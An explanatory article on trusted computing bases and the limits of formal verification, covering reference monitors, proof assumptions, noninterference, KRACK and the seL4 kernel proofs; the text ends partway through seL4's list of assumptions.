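# Trusted computing bases and the limits of formal verification for hardware and firmware

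## What a trusted computing base is and what a proof about it says

A trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of hardware, firmware (the low-level software that ships with the hardware) and other software that must behave correctly for a computer's security policy to hold. The policy sets who may read, change or run what. On a rented server, for example, one customer's program must not read another customer's memory. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design has a stated property, usually with a computer checking each step. Engineers have applied it to security mechanisms since about 1970. The TCB is the natural place to use it because a fault there can give an attacker everything on the machine.

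### Trusted and trustworthy

In *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a report for the US research organisation MITRE, Nibaldi (1979) used the term for all the access control mechanisms in an operating system. The US Department of Defense (1985) then spread the term by building its criteria for rating computers that handle classified data around the same idea. That standard, commonly called the Orange Book, sorts products into classes and applies the name TCB to "the security-relevant portions of a system". The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, now defines it as all the protection mechanisms in a computer's hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy.

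It is safer to define the trusted computing base as every component whose failure could break the security policy, whatever its job. These official wordings suggest that it includes only the components that enforce the policy, which is slightly too narrow. A network card enforces no policy, but on many machines a faulty one can overwrite the operating system's memory and so disable the software that does.

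A component is trusted, in this sense, if the policy fails when the component fails, and trustworthy if there is good reason to expect that it will not fail. A buggy driver that runs with full privileges is trusted without being trustworthy. Constable, Sutton and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Verification of a Modern Boot Loader*, describe two ways to narrow the gap between what is trusted and what is trustworthy. Designers can shrink the TCB, for instance with processor features that shield one program from the rest of the system, or they can make what stays inside more trustworthy, with safer programming languages or with proof. An easily overlooked drawback of shielding is that the hardware that provides it becomes part of the TCB.

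Even a flawless TCB depends on the people who configure it. The telecommunications standards body ATIS, in its entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, notes that correct enforcement of a security policy requires correct mechanisms, protection of those mechanisms, and correct input of the policy's parameters. For example, if an administrator labels a secret file as public, the TCB will allow public access to it.

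### The reference monitor

The idea of separating the security-critical part of a system, so that someone can examine it completely, arose because the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of specialists that no commercial system could withstand a user who set out to subvert it from within. Every known team that had attacked such systems as a test had got in. Anderson added that a test team can reveal flaws, but if it finds none, the security of the system remains unknown.

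The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access by a program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, device or region of memory, and the permitted operations in each cell. When a program tries to write to a file, the monitor checks the corresponding cell and allows the write only if "write" is listed there.

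In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson set three requirements for any implementation. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing. The machine must always invoke it. If a program runs with the checks off, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other requirements too. Finally, it must be small enough that its analysis and tests can be assured to be complete. Anderson explained that this last requirement means the mechanism must be capable of being proved correct.

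GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe, met none of the three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but to read or write a disk, the program had to call the operating system. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement turned off, so the check did not always apply. Treating the operating system itself as the reference monitor would not have helped, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it.

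The panel proposed gathering the security functions into a small "security kernel" and verifying that. But twelve years later Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, complained that security kernels tended to be large, complex and unstructured because they had to perform every trusted function. He proposed a bottom layer that would only keep programs apart and control the channels between them.

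### The layers underneath

Anderson's model took properly working hardware for granted. The panel thought this reasonable, since hardware faults had so far had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. On a present-day computer the same assumption covers a good deal more, because the software that enforces the policy rests on, or runs beside, several other layers:

- Silicon: the physical circuits that store bits and carry out operations on them.
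- Microcode: low-level code inside the processor that carries out its more complicated instructions, and that the manufacturer can update.
- Boot firmware: the code that prepares memory and devices when the machine starts, and then loads the operating system.
- Management processors: small separate computers on the chip or circuit board, with their own firmware, that start, monitor or remotely control the main one.
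- Devices with direct memory access (DMA): network cards, disk controllers and graphics cards that read and write memory without passing through the processor.
- Hypervisor or kernel: the most privileged software, which keeps virtual machines (a hypervisor) or programs (a kernel) apart.

An application is part of the trusted computing base when it enforces part of the security policy itself, as a database does when it decides which customer may see which record. For an ordinary web server, Constable and colleagues include the hardware, firmware, boot loader, operating system and web server software, which could easily come to millions of lines of code. A proof usually covers one layer or part of one. The verification boundary separates what has a machine-checked proof from what people trust without one.

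### Specification, model and proof

To prove something about a layer, an engineer first writes a formal specification, a statement in mathematical logic of what the layer must do or must never do. Logic does not apply directly to silicon, so the engineer also needs a model, a mathematical description of the layer. The proof is an argument that the model meets the specification. A proof assumption is anything the argument takes as given.

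A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers, *a* and *b*, is about the smallest useful example. Its specification is that the output bits, together with the final carry, represent *a* + *b*. There are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸, so testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years.

The proof takes a few lines. In the model, position *k* of the circuit receives one bit from each number, aₖ and bₖ, and a carry cₖ from the position below. It outputs a sum bit sₖ and a new carry cₖ₊₁ such that

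aₖ + bₖ + cₖ = sₖ + 2cₖ₊₁.

Three input bits have only eight combinations, so anyone can check this equation against the gates by hand. Now let Aₖ, Bₖ and Sₖ be the numbers that the lowest *k* bits of *a*, *b* and the output represent. The claim is that, for every *k*,

Aₖ + Bₖ = Sₖ + 2ᵏcₖ.

At *k* = 0 both sides are zero if no carry enters the lowest position. Suppose the claim holds for some *k*. Adding 2ᵏ(aₖ + bₖ) to both sides turns the left side into Aₖ₊₁ + Bₖ₊₁ and the right side into Sₖ + 2ᵏ(aₖ + bₖ + cₖ). By the gate equation, the right side equals Sₖ + 2ᵏsₖ + 2ᵏ⁺¹cₖ₊₁, which is Sₖ₊₁ + 2ᵏ⁺¹cₖ₊₁. So the claim holds for *k* + 1, and at *k* = 64 it is the specification. Eight cases and one step of algebra cover all 2¹²⁸ pairs, and automatic tools routinely produce such proofs.

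Even for a circuit this small, the proof depends on assumptions. The carry into the lowest position must be zero, the real wires must connect the gates as they do in the model, and each gate must compute what its equation requires. The model also leaves out time and electrical power. If the real circuit took longer on some inputs than on others, an attacker who timed it might learn something about the inputs, and the theorem would not rule this out.

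Results about whole processors and operating systems have the same form: if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, then property *P* holds of model *M*. A conclusion about a physical machine also requires the premise that the machine behaves like *M* in every respect that matters to *P*.

That premise can be hard to check. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, examine a proof by Khakpour and colleagues that, on ARMv7 processors, a program's instructions leak nothing to another program in separate memory. The model records what each instruction does to the registers, the memory and some other processor state. It has no clock, so the theorem applies only to an attacker who cannot measure time. ARM's manual also leaves some results "UNKNOWN", which means they can vary from one moment to the next, but the model gives each one a single fixed value. One could therefore prove in the model that an instruction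 with an UNKNOWN result always returns the same value, but the proof would be worthless for real chips. Murray and van Oorschot think the mismatch is probably harmless for the isolation property, because the manual forbids UNKNOWN values from revealing protected information. Still, finding it requires a close reading of about 7,000 lines of definitions.

### What a proof is worth

Murray and van Oorschot base their wider argument on the difference between deductive and inductive statements. A deductive statement follows from axioms by rules of logic and concerns abstractions. An inductive statement concerns the world and rests on observation. A proof is deductive, while "this server keeps its customers' data apart" is inductive, so a proof alone cannot establish the claim about the server, and nothing that happens to the server can refute the proof. For example, a machine vulnerable to Rowhammer,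 an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, is insecure even if its software is verified. The theorem about the software is still true of its model, in which a cell changes only when a program writes to it.

Observation can improve the model. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of code that reads an array element only after checking that its position lies within the array. One could model the processor's cache, its small fast memory, and prove that the code alters only the parts of the cache that its own variables can occupy. The Spectre attack, made public in January 2018, showed that many processors load elements from outside the array before the check is complete, which alters other parts of the cache. Engineers can add this behaviour to the model, but they may later have to add other features of the processor.

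Some of the confusion over what a proof delivers comes from the word "secure", which Murray and van Oorschot find can mean that a system withstands:

1. the attacks that people actually carry out over some fixed period;
2. all possible attacks;
3. all attacks feasible for an attacker with specified computing power and specified means of observation.

A proof can support only a claim of security against an attacker whose powers an engineer has written into the model. The list of what that attacker can do and observe is called the attacker model. Non-experts tend to hear a promise of safety from all possible attacks. In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's FAQ disclaims any such guarantee.

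A proof is useful even though it establishes nothing about the deployed machine by itself. Murray and van Oorschot argue, using a phrase from earlier work by Herley and van Oorschot, that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". An evaluator can then focus on the assumptions that connect the proof to the real machine instead of searching the whole implementation for errors. The seL4 developers make the same case in *What the Proofs Assume*, and accept that people will always have to validate some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world by other means.

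The reply is persuasive partly because the alternatives to proof rest on worse assumptions. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, supports a claim that the program has no memory errors only if the program never reaches a state in use that it did not reach in testing. Murray and van Oorschot judge, by intuition alone, that the chance of this assumption holding is vanishingly small for any non-trivial program. With a proof, one can at least investigate the assumptions one at a time.

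A proof's assumptions differ in who could make them true. Some concern how the owner sets up the machine, and the owner can meet these, for example by switching off a certain feature and doing without it. Others concern the attacker, whom the owner does not control. Murray and van Oorschot see a moral hazard in these, because the people doing a proof can make it succeed by assuming a weaker attacker. Still others concern the system's surroundings, above all that the hardware meets its specification.

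The reply holds only if someone has found the assumptions and they describe a system in use, and neither is certain. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he had needed about a person-week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to lecture on it. Dowling and Paterson, who analysed the WireGuard protocol for encrypted network connections, added a message to the protocol so that standard proof techniques would apply. Their proof therefore covers a variant, and it does not show whether the original was insecure or only hard to analyse. Murray and van Oorschot borrow the term "dangling proof" for a result that corresponds to no real system.

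Working on a proof can be useful even if it is never finished and so guarantees nothing, because the work forces people to go through a system in detail, and they find faults on the way. Lowe used this kind of formal analysis to discover a decades-old flaw in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which two parties use to establish each other's identity.

Murray and van Oorschot expect a proof to keep some value when one of its assumptions turns out to be false, but they know of no way to measure how much. The adder example suggests that this depends on where the false assumption enters the argument. If a gate at position 40 is faulty, the theorem about the full sum no longer applies, but the steps for lower positions don't use that gate, so the lowest 40 bits are still correct. If a stray carry enters at position 0, every sum is wrong. In a large proof, someone has to go back through the argument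 to find out which of these has happened, because the theorem as published doesn't show it.

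## Deciding what must be trusted and stating the property

Before looking at any proof, someone judging a claim of verified security has to determine which components could break the security policy and what property the proof establishes.

### An inventory for one server

A rented server might run an untrusted program in one virtual machine and another customer's work in a second. The policy is that the untrusted program must not read or change the other customer's data. To decide what belongs in the TCB, an evaluator assumes that each component in turn does the worst its position in the system allows, and asks whether that could violate the policy.

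| Component | Misbehaviour that would break the policy |
|---|---|
| Processor and microcode | An instruction in one virtual machine reads memory belonging to the other |
| Boot firmware | It loads an altered hypervisor |
| System management code (firmware that stays active after start-up, with more privilege than the hypervisor) | It reads or rewrites any memory |
| Management processors | They install altered boot firmware |
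| Firmware in network cards and disk controllers | It overwrites the hypervisor by DMA |
| IOMMU (the hardware unit that restricts DMA) | It lets a device reach memory outside its allotted region |
| Hypervisor | It gives the untrusted program access to the other customer's memory |
| Host administration software | It copies the other virtual machine's disk to the wrong place |
| Compiler and linker that built the hypervisor | They drop a security check from the finished code |
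| Attestation verifier | It approves a tampered server, and the customer sends secrets to it |

The TCB excludes the operating system inside the untrusted program's own virtual machine, because the hypervisor must enforce the policy even if the program has already taken that system over. It includes the other customer's operating system, since a flaw there could expose that customer's data over the network. The data centre's backup generator is excluded because its failure would stop the server without revealing or altering anything. If the policy also promised uninterrupted service, the TCB would include the generator.

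Published code sizes give some idea of how much the list contains. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024), which describes a system for checking computations on encrypted data, puts the hypervisor Xen and the boot firmware coreboot at about 200,000 lines each, and seL4 at tens of thousands. The firmware that runs at the highest privilege level on Arm processors can be larger still. *CCX* (2026) counts about 593,000 lines in one version, about 143,000 of them in a cryptographic library.

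Such figures tend to be too low, because they mostly come from researchers who are presenting a new system and want its TCB to look small. The system in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* has a TCB of 40,000 to 60,000 lines, but that count leaves out the system management code and some microcode, which the manufacturers do not publish and which the paper treats as part of the hardware. *MicroHasTEE* (2026), which describes isolating Haskell programs on small Arm chips, acknowledges that its security depends on a C compiler, a C library, a linker and an assembler, but omits all four from its table to keep the presentation simple. *CCX* reports that its design adds 4,462 lines to the firmware, an increase of less than 1 percent. That is a fair measure of how much code the design adds, but anyone who uses it also relies on the other 593,000 lines.

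The count also depends on whose policy must be enforced. The other customer may not want to trust the hypervisor, and can rent a confidential virtual machine, a form of trusted execution environment (TEE) in which the processor shields the whole virtual machine from the host's software. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) puts the TCB of an ordinary virtual machine at 7.7 million lines and that of a confidential one at 4.8 million. The second figure excludes the hypervisor but still includes the customer's own full operating system. Gramine, which replaces the full operating system with a library, reduces the total to 2 million, and the paper's own design reduces it to roughly a quarter of the 4.8 million.

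Cloud customers can check some of these components remotely by attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software it is running. *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential virtual machines at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, separates the components that a customer can check by attestation from those that the customer must trust implicitly, typically the TEE's hardware and firmware. A component that passes the check is still in the TCB, because attestation only identifies the code, which may have bugs.

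### The verifier on another machine

Evaluators can easily forget the attestation verifier because it usually runs somewhere else. It checks the signature on the hardware's report and compares the reported software with a list of approved versions. Each make of TEE has its own report format, and cloud providers wrap the reports in their own formats, so a verifier needs separate code for each. Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats two processor makers' technologies as four platforms because each has one form on bare metal and another on Microsoft's cloud.

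*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) objects that Trustee and a similar framework, Veraison, run this code as plugins without isolating them from the rest of the verifier. The plugins parse data that an attacker may have written. They also link large C and C++ libraries such as OpenSSL, whose certificate parser has had flaws that let attackers run their own code remotely. A bug in the plugin for one obscure platform can therefore corrupt the verdicts on all other platforms.

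Sadri Sinaki and colleagues instead send the platform-specific code along with the report and run it in a WebAssembly sandbox, which confines it to a few permitted operations. The verifier includes a hash of that code in its signed result, so the customer can decide whether to accept a verdict that depends on it. They claim that supporting another platform adds nothing to the TCB. This is true for attacks that try to take over the verifier, provided that the sandbox holds, and the sandbox's runtime and compiler are part of the TCB. But if the code for some platform wrongly accepts a forged report, the verdict for that platform is wrong even if the sandbox holds, so they keep each platform's code in a separate "result-correctness" TCB.

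### Shrinking the list

Moving code out of a kernel doesn't shorten the list of what must be trusted if the code keeps its privileges. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) illustrates this with a print spooler, the program that queues users' files for a printer. Military kernels of the time barred a program running at a high classification from altering anything at a lower one, because the change could leak secrets. A spooler has to read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest. The rule then forbids it to delete a low-classification file after printing it.

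Designers avoided the problem by making the spooler a "trusted process", exempt from the rule. But security then no longer depends on the kernel alone, so someone has to verify the kernel and the exempt processes together. Rushby complained that nobody had a formal account of what an exempt process must satisfy, and that there was therefore no real justification for calling such systems verified.

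In the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified computer and a less classified one, exempt processes did the most sensitive work. A human officer had to approve each message going down. The kernel's main rule allowed information to flow only upwards, so every approved message had to pass through code written to bypass that rule. Verifying that code took far more resources than the developers had planned.

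Rushby proposed first imagining each function in its own box, with cables only between boxes that need to communicate. His example is a device that encrypts a computer's traffic before it reaches a network. A "red" component receives plain data from the computer, an encryption unit encrypts it, and a "black" component sends the result to the network. The red and black components must also exchange unencrypted packet headers, so a separate cable, the bypass, connects them directly. The device must never let user data reach the network unencrypted.

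The red component's software is too large to verify, and a fault in it could send unencrypted user data over the bypass. Rushby therefore put a small program, the censor, on the bypass to check that everything passing through looks like a legitimate header. With the parts in separate boxes, the censor is the only software that has to be correct. The TCB also includes the encryption unit, which is a physical device. Even a correct censor only reduces leaks to a rate that the owner finds acceptable, since a malicious red component could still encode data in well-formed headers.

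A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on a single processor. Its only job is to make programs run as if they were in separate boxes connected only by the specified cables. It contains no rules about users or classifications, so one team can verify the kernel while another verifies the censor, and neither proof depends on the details of the other. On the rented server, a hypervisor that only kept virtual machines apart would serve this purpose, and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine is a recent component with a similar aim.

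Rushby expected sceptics to object that the boxes still depend on one another. A print server, for instance, needs special permission from the file server to delete files. He answered that a conventional kernel has the same dependencies, only less visibly, and that it is easier to specify exactly which files the print server may delete than to justify a general exemption from the security rule. This is convincing for the software, but programs on one processor share its circuits, unlike physically separate boxes, so their isolation depends on the processor.

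### Functional correctness and integrity

Once the list is complete, someone has to state what each component on it must do. Functional correctness means that a component does what its specification describes. Engineers often prove it by refinement, which compares a concrete system *C*, such as the code, with a more abstract description *A*. In the version that Constable and colleagues use for their boot loader, each system responds to an event by moving from its current state to one of a set of possible next states. *C* refines *A* if, for every initial state *g* and every sequence of events *e*,

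Exec_C(*g*, *e*) ⊆ Exec_A(*g*, *e*),

where Exec gives the set of possible final states, restricted to the features that both descriptions share.

Suppose a memory allocator's specification allows it to return any free page, and the code always returns the free page with the lowest number. The code refines the specification because every result it produces is permitted. If the code could ever return a page already in use, it would not refine the specification. When refinement holds, any statement of the form "if *P* holds before the run, *Q* holds after it" that is true of the specification *A* is also true of the code *C*. Engineers can therefore prove such statements about a short specification instead of proving them directly about the code.

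A boot loader that failed on every input would satisfy the formula, because Constable and colleagues represent failure by an empty set of next states, and the empty set is contained in every set. A useful proof therefore also has to show that the code does not fail.

Integrity is the narrower property that a program changes only what it has permission to change. Let *W* be the set of memory addresses that the program may write, and let *m*(*a*) and *m*′(*a*) be the contents of address *a* before and after a step. Integrity requires that

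*m*′(*a*) = *m*(*a*) for every address *a* outside *W*.

The steps must include those the kernel takes at the program's request. Otherwise, a program could satisfy the formula by having the kernel do the writing.

### Noninterference

Secrecy is harder to state. Rushby noted that the kernel of UCLA Secure Unix, an early verified design, guaranteed that no program could access an object without recorded permission. This protected the stored data but not the information in it, because a program with legitimate access could still signal what it had read to a program without access. The model used in the verification could not express such a leak.

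Noninterference expresses it by comparing two runs that differ only in the secret. Let *p* stand for all the public inputs, including whatever the attacker chooses, and let *s* and *s*′ be two values of the secret. Let Obs be everything the attacker can observe during a run. The property is that

Obs(*p*, *s*) = Obs(*p*, *s*′) for all *p*, *s* and *s*′.

If this holds, the attacker's observations are the same whatever the secret is, and so reveal nothing about it. In the following program, the attacker sees only the final value of `out`:

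```
x := s + p
x := x - s
out := x
```

The program reads the secret and computes with it, but `out` is always equal to *p*. Two runs with the same *p* give the same output, so noninterference holds. A rule that forbade the program to touch the secret would have rejected it needlessly. The next program does leak:

```
x := 0
if s > p then x := 1
out := x
```

The output depends on `s` even though no line copies `s` into `out`. With *p* = 50, a secret of 20 gives the output 0 and a secret of 80 gives 1, so noninterference fails. Each run leaks only one bit, but if the secret is a whole number from 0 to 127, an attacker who can choose *p* can halve the remaining possibilities each time and find the secret in seven runs.

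Whether a program satisfies noninterference also depends on what Obs contains. Here the secret is again a whole number, zero or greater:

```
x := 0
while x < s do x := x + 1
out := p
```

The program is secure if the attacker sees only `out`, because the output is always *p*. It is insecure if the attacker can also measure running time, because the loop runs *s* times, so a larger secret takes longer. The program and the attacker's actions are the same in both cases. An attacker model that lists only actions, such as running any code or sending any packet, leaves Obs undefined, so the formula is neither true nor false.

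Refinement does not automatically preserve noninterference. For example, a specification might let a component output either 0 or 1, whatever the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same for both values of the bit, so the specification reveals nothing about the secret. Code that outputs the secret bit refines this specification, because 0 and 1 are both permitted, but it leaks the secret. Engineers must either remove such free choices from whatever the attacker can observe or prove noninterference for the code separately.

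### What the highest US rating required

The US Department of Defense made formal statements of this kind a condition of A1, the top class in its Orange Book. An A1 system had the same security functions as one in the class below, B3. What set it apart was the evidence that its developers had to supply:

- a formal model of the security policy, with a proof that the model was consistent;
- a formal top-level specification, describing what the TCB does and which hardware and firmware mechanisms it uses to keep programs apart;
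- an argument that this specification conforms to the model, formal wherever tools for it existed;
- an informal argument that the implementation conforms to the specification;
- a formal analysis of covert channels, with a justification for each one left in place.

A covert channel lets one program signal to another through something not intended to carry messages. For instance, one program might fill and empty a disk while the other checks how much space is left. The standard required covert-channel analysis, so evaluators had to look beyond explicit permissions, but it accepted informal methods for analysing timing channels and for comparing the specification with the code. The verification boundary of an A1 system could therefore lie above the code, with theorems covering the design and people judging whether the code matched it.

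Digital Equipment Corporation spent much of the 1980s building the VAX security kernel, a hypervisor for its VAX computers, to this standard. It cancelled the project in 1990, before putting the kernel on sale, because it saw too few customers. Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012), in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*, reviewed what the project could teach later designers about access control, layering, keeping a system small and verifying assurance. The cancellation shows that a company could do most of the work for the highest rating and still decide the product was not worth selling, but it is not evidence that the security argument was wrong.

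### A proof that left out the decisive step

A security proof for Wi-Fi was correct but addressed the wrong property. In WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, a device and an access point exchange four messages, called the 4-way handshake, to agree on a fresh session key. Researchers had proved the handshake secure, and it had gone 14 years without a successful attack, but *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) broke the protection it provides.

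The attack, known as KRACK, exploits how the handshake handles lost messages. When the device receives the third message, it installs the session key and replies with the fourth. If the reply never arrives, the access point resends the third message, and the device reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter. An attacker in radio range can cause this by blocking the reply.

Resetting the counter is dangerous because of how the encryption works. From the key *k* and the counter *n*, the device computes a string of bits *K*(*k*, *n*) and combines it with the message *m* by the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕, to get *m* ⊕ *K*(*k*, *n*). If two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ go out under the same key and counter, the attacker can combine the two encrypted versions. The bit string cancels:

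(*m*₁ ⊕ *K*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *K*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

Anyone who knows or can guess the first message can now calculate the second, without ever learning the key.

The earlier proof established that the session key stays secret and that each side confirms the other's identity. Both properties hold throughout the attack. The proof's model did not cover installing the key, so the theorem did not limit how often a device could install it. Users needed a guarantee that no device ever encrypts two different packets with the same key and counter.

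Fixing the standard took more than one attempt. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) found that an attacker could still make devices reinstall the key for group traffic by combining handshake messages with messages meant for devices waking from sleep. Some products also had their own faults, such as accepting a replayed fourth message. They concluded that preventing key reinstallation was harder than expected, and recommended formal modelling of the wider Wi-Fi standard, including the steps that the earlier proof had left out.

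The same mismatch occurs with checks much simpler than a proof. Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, examined 75 security incidents from 2014 to 2025 in which a file, message or request passed a correctly working check and still led to a compromise. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, customers installed an update with a valid signature. The signature established that the update came from the holder of SolarWinds' key and that nobody had changed it since. Customers also needed to know that the company had built the update from the intended source code, and it had not. Kim and colleagues recommend writing down, for each check, what a pass establishes and what the receiver then assumes. They included only incidents in which a working check was passed, discarding six in which the check was missing or broken, so the total does not show how common the problem is among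 all attacks. The incidents cover operating systems, cloud services, network equipment and software supply chains, which suggests that the mistake is not specific to any one of them.

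## Proving a kernel or hypervisor correct

The best-studied proof about a TCB component concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel reduced to the few functions that need full hardware privileges. Device drivers and file systems run on it as ordinary programs. A program can act on an object, such as a region of memory or another program, only if it holds a capability, a token that names the object and grants rights over it. The original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The first proof, which a research group in Sydney completed in 2009, covered 7,500 of the lines of C.

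### Four descriptions of one kernel

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) links four descriptions of seL4, each more detailed than the last. For example, the scheduler selects which thread (a sequence of instructions in progress) uses the processor next. Suppose thread A has priority 200, thread B has priority 100, and both are ready to run.

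- The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, or an idle thread that does no work. It may pick A, B or the idle thread.
- The executable specification fixes the method. The scheduler searches a queue for each priority, starting with the highest, and finds A. Engineers wrote this version in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.
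- The C code does the same search with pointers and arrays. Engineers wrote it by hand to make it fast.
- The binary is the list of machine instructions that the processor runs.

Refinement connects each description to the one above it. Reasoning about entire runs of a kernel would be unmanageable, so Klein and colleagues prove a property of single steps, known as forward simulation. They define a relation *R* between concrete states *s* and abstract states *σ*. The kernel's record of who passed which capability to whom, for instance, is a tree in the abstract specification and a linked list in the executable one, and *R* says which lists represent which trees. They then prove that

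if *R*(*s*, *σ*) holds and *s* can step to *s*′, then *σ* can step to some *σ*′ for which *R*(*s*′, *σ*′) holds.

Applying this step by step gives a matching abstract run for every concrete run. *R* must be equality for anything that programs outside the kernel can see, so they cannot observe behaviour that the specification rules out. The proof also excludes failure, which covers crashes, invalid memory accesses and violations of the C standard.

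The proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one checks the design. According to the project's 2010 paper, *seL4*, this proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes related to bugs in the design or algorithms, such as missing checks on user input. The proof that the C code refines the executable specification checks the programming. It uncovered 160 bugs, mostly typos and misreadings of the specification. Many of the bugs could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16 of the 160.

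Together the two proofs show that the C code refines the abstract specification, which is the result people usually quote. But the abstract specification sets no scheduling policy, so a kernel that always chose B over A, or left the processor idle, would also satisfy it. Anyone who relies on priorities needs the theorem about the executable specification.

### Carrying an invariant through a system call

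Forward simulation works only if the kernel starts each step in a sensible state. Engineers therefore prove invariants, conditions that hold whenever the kernel starts work and again when it finishes. The 2010 paper counts about 80 of them for seL4. A simple one is that no two kernel objects overlap in memory.

One function in seL4 changes a thread's priority. For a thread that is waiting in a queue, it does roughly this:

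```
remove thread from queue[old]
add thread to queue[new]
thread.priority := new
```

A sensible invariant is that every thread in a queue is in the queue for its recorded priority. Suppose it holds when a program requests a change to a thread's priority. The kernel first checks the request and the program's authority to make it. This phase alters nothing, so the invariant still holds, and the kernel can return an error if a check fails. The kernel then makes the change in a phase designed so that it cannot fail. After the second line the invariant is false, because the thread is in the queue for its new priority but its recorded priority is still the old one. The third line records the new priority, which makes the invariant true again.

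No other code that relies on the invariant may run between those two lines. seL4 keeps interrupts (signals that make the processor switch to other work) turned off during nearly all of its operations. A few long operations, such as destroying an object, check for waiting interrupts at chosen points. If the kernel finds one, it leaves the operation in a consistent state, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation, including its checks. The proof also covers only one processor core, since a second core could read the queues between the two lines.

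When the call ends, the program resumes. In the model, it can make any change to the memory it can reach, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. The invariant still holds because programs cannot reach the queues, which the engineers also had to prove.

Invariants take a lot of work to prove because every operation in the kernel has to preserve all of them. A stray pointer in the code for sending messages could corrupt a scheduler queue, so the proof for that code has to cover the queues too. Proving invariants took 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement.

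### Taking the compiler off the trusted list

A proof about C code guarantees nothing about the running kernel if the compiler mistranslates the code. Klein and colleagues first tried CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, but the verified kernel crashed. The fault was in the instructions for the linker, the tool that combines the compiled pieces into one file. They relied on behavior of the usual compiler, GCC, that the C standard does not guarantee. The kernel also deliberately violates the standard in places, for instance by turning integers into memory addresses, and Klein and colleagues understood that CompCert's theorem does not apply to such code.

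They turned to translation validation, which checks one output of a compiler and leaves open whether the compiler is correct in general. It has three stages:

1. A tool reads the finished binary and works out, with a proof, what each compiled function does. It relies on a formal model of the Arm instruction set that its developers had tested extensively against real processors.
2. The same functions already have a mathematical meaning from the proof about the C code.
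3. Automatic solvers try to prove, for each function, that the binary version refines the C version.

The third stage fails if the compiler or linker has changed what a function does, whether through a bug or sabotage, so neither tool needs to be in the TCB. But the argument now depends on the model of the instruction set and on the solvers. seL4's developers acknowledge that two of the solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, give less assurance than Isabelle/HOL. In 2014 the method did not yet work at every optimisation level above GCC's lowest, so a user who wanted the guarantee had to compile the kernel with approved settings.

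### What the security theorems add

Functional correctness does not make a kernel secure, because the specification could let one program overwrite another. Later proofs establish security properties of the abstract specification and show that they also hold for the code. A companion to the integrity theorem, on authority confinement, establishes that programs cannot gain or pass on authority without explicit permission. The information-flow theorem is a form of noninterference. These proofs took much less work than the original correctness proof because they used a short specification instead of the C code.

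To prove the information-flow theorem, the engineers had to refine their model of user programs. The earlier model overstated what a program could do by letting it change all user-accessible memory. This was safe for proving functional correctness, but it ignored how the kernel's memory settings restrict each program. The new model records which memory each program can reach while it runs.

All these guarantees depend on how the owner configures the system. Integrity fails if the owner gives two components write access to each other's memory. Confidentiality holds only between the scheduling domains the owner defines, not between threads in the same domain. For some configurations, the project also offers a program that reads a description of who may access what and provably sets up the system to match.

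### What the proof cost

Klein and colleagues put the development of the seL4 kernel at 2.2 person-years and the proof of its functional correctness at about 20. Nine of those 20 went into general tools and methods, and the other 11 went into the proof specific to seL4, roughly eight on the first refinement and three on the second. In 2010 the team estimated that a similar new kernel would take eight person-years, including six for its proof.

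The proof grew from 200,000 lines to 480,000 by 2014 as the team added the security theorems and other results. It is now nearly a million lines long, according to *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it.

Changing a verified kernel also requires updating its proof, and the size of a change is a poor guide to the effort involved. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. A faster way of replying to messages altered less than 5 percent of the code, but it broke important invariants about capabilities, and the new proof took about a person-year. A vendor under pressure has a reason to ship such a change before updating the proof, so an evaluator should check that the proof matches the version in use.

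### The assumptions that remain

The current seL4 list of assumptions has seven entries:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on Arm, and a similar number on other processors, handle entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware. The proof takes them to be correct.
- **Hardware.** The machine behaves as the model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating limits.
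- **Cache and address-translation management.** The processor keeps copies of recent data in caches and of recent address translations in a buffer, the TLB, and the kernel must clear these at the right times. The proof assumes that it does, and that this has no other effect on the kernel's behaviour.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines put the kernel into its initial state. The proof starts after they have run.
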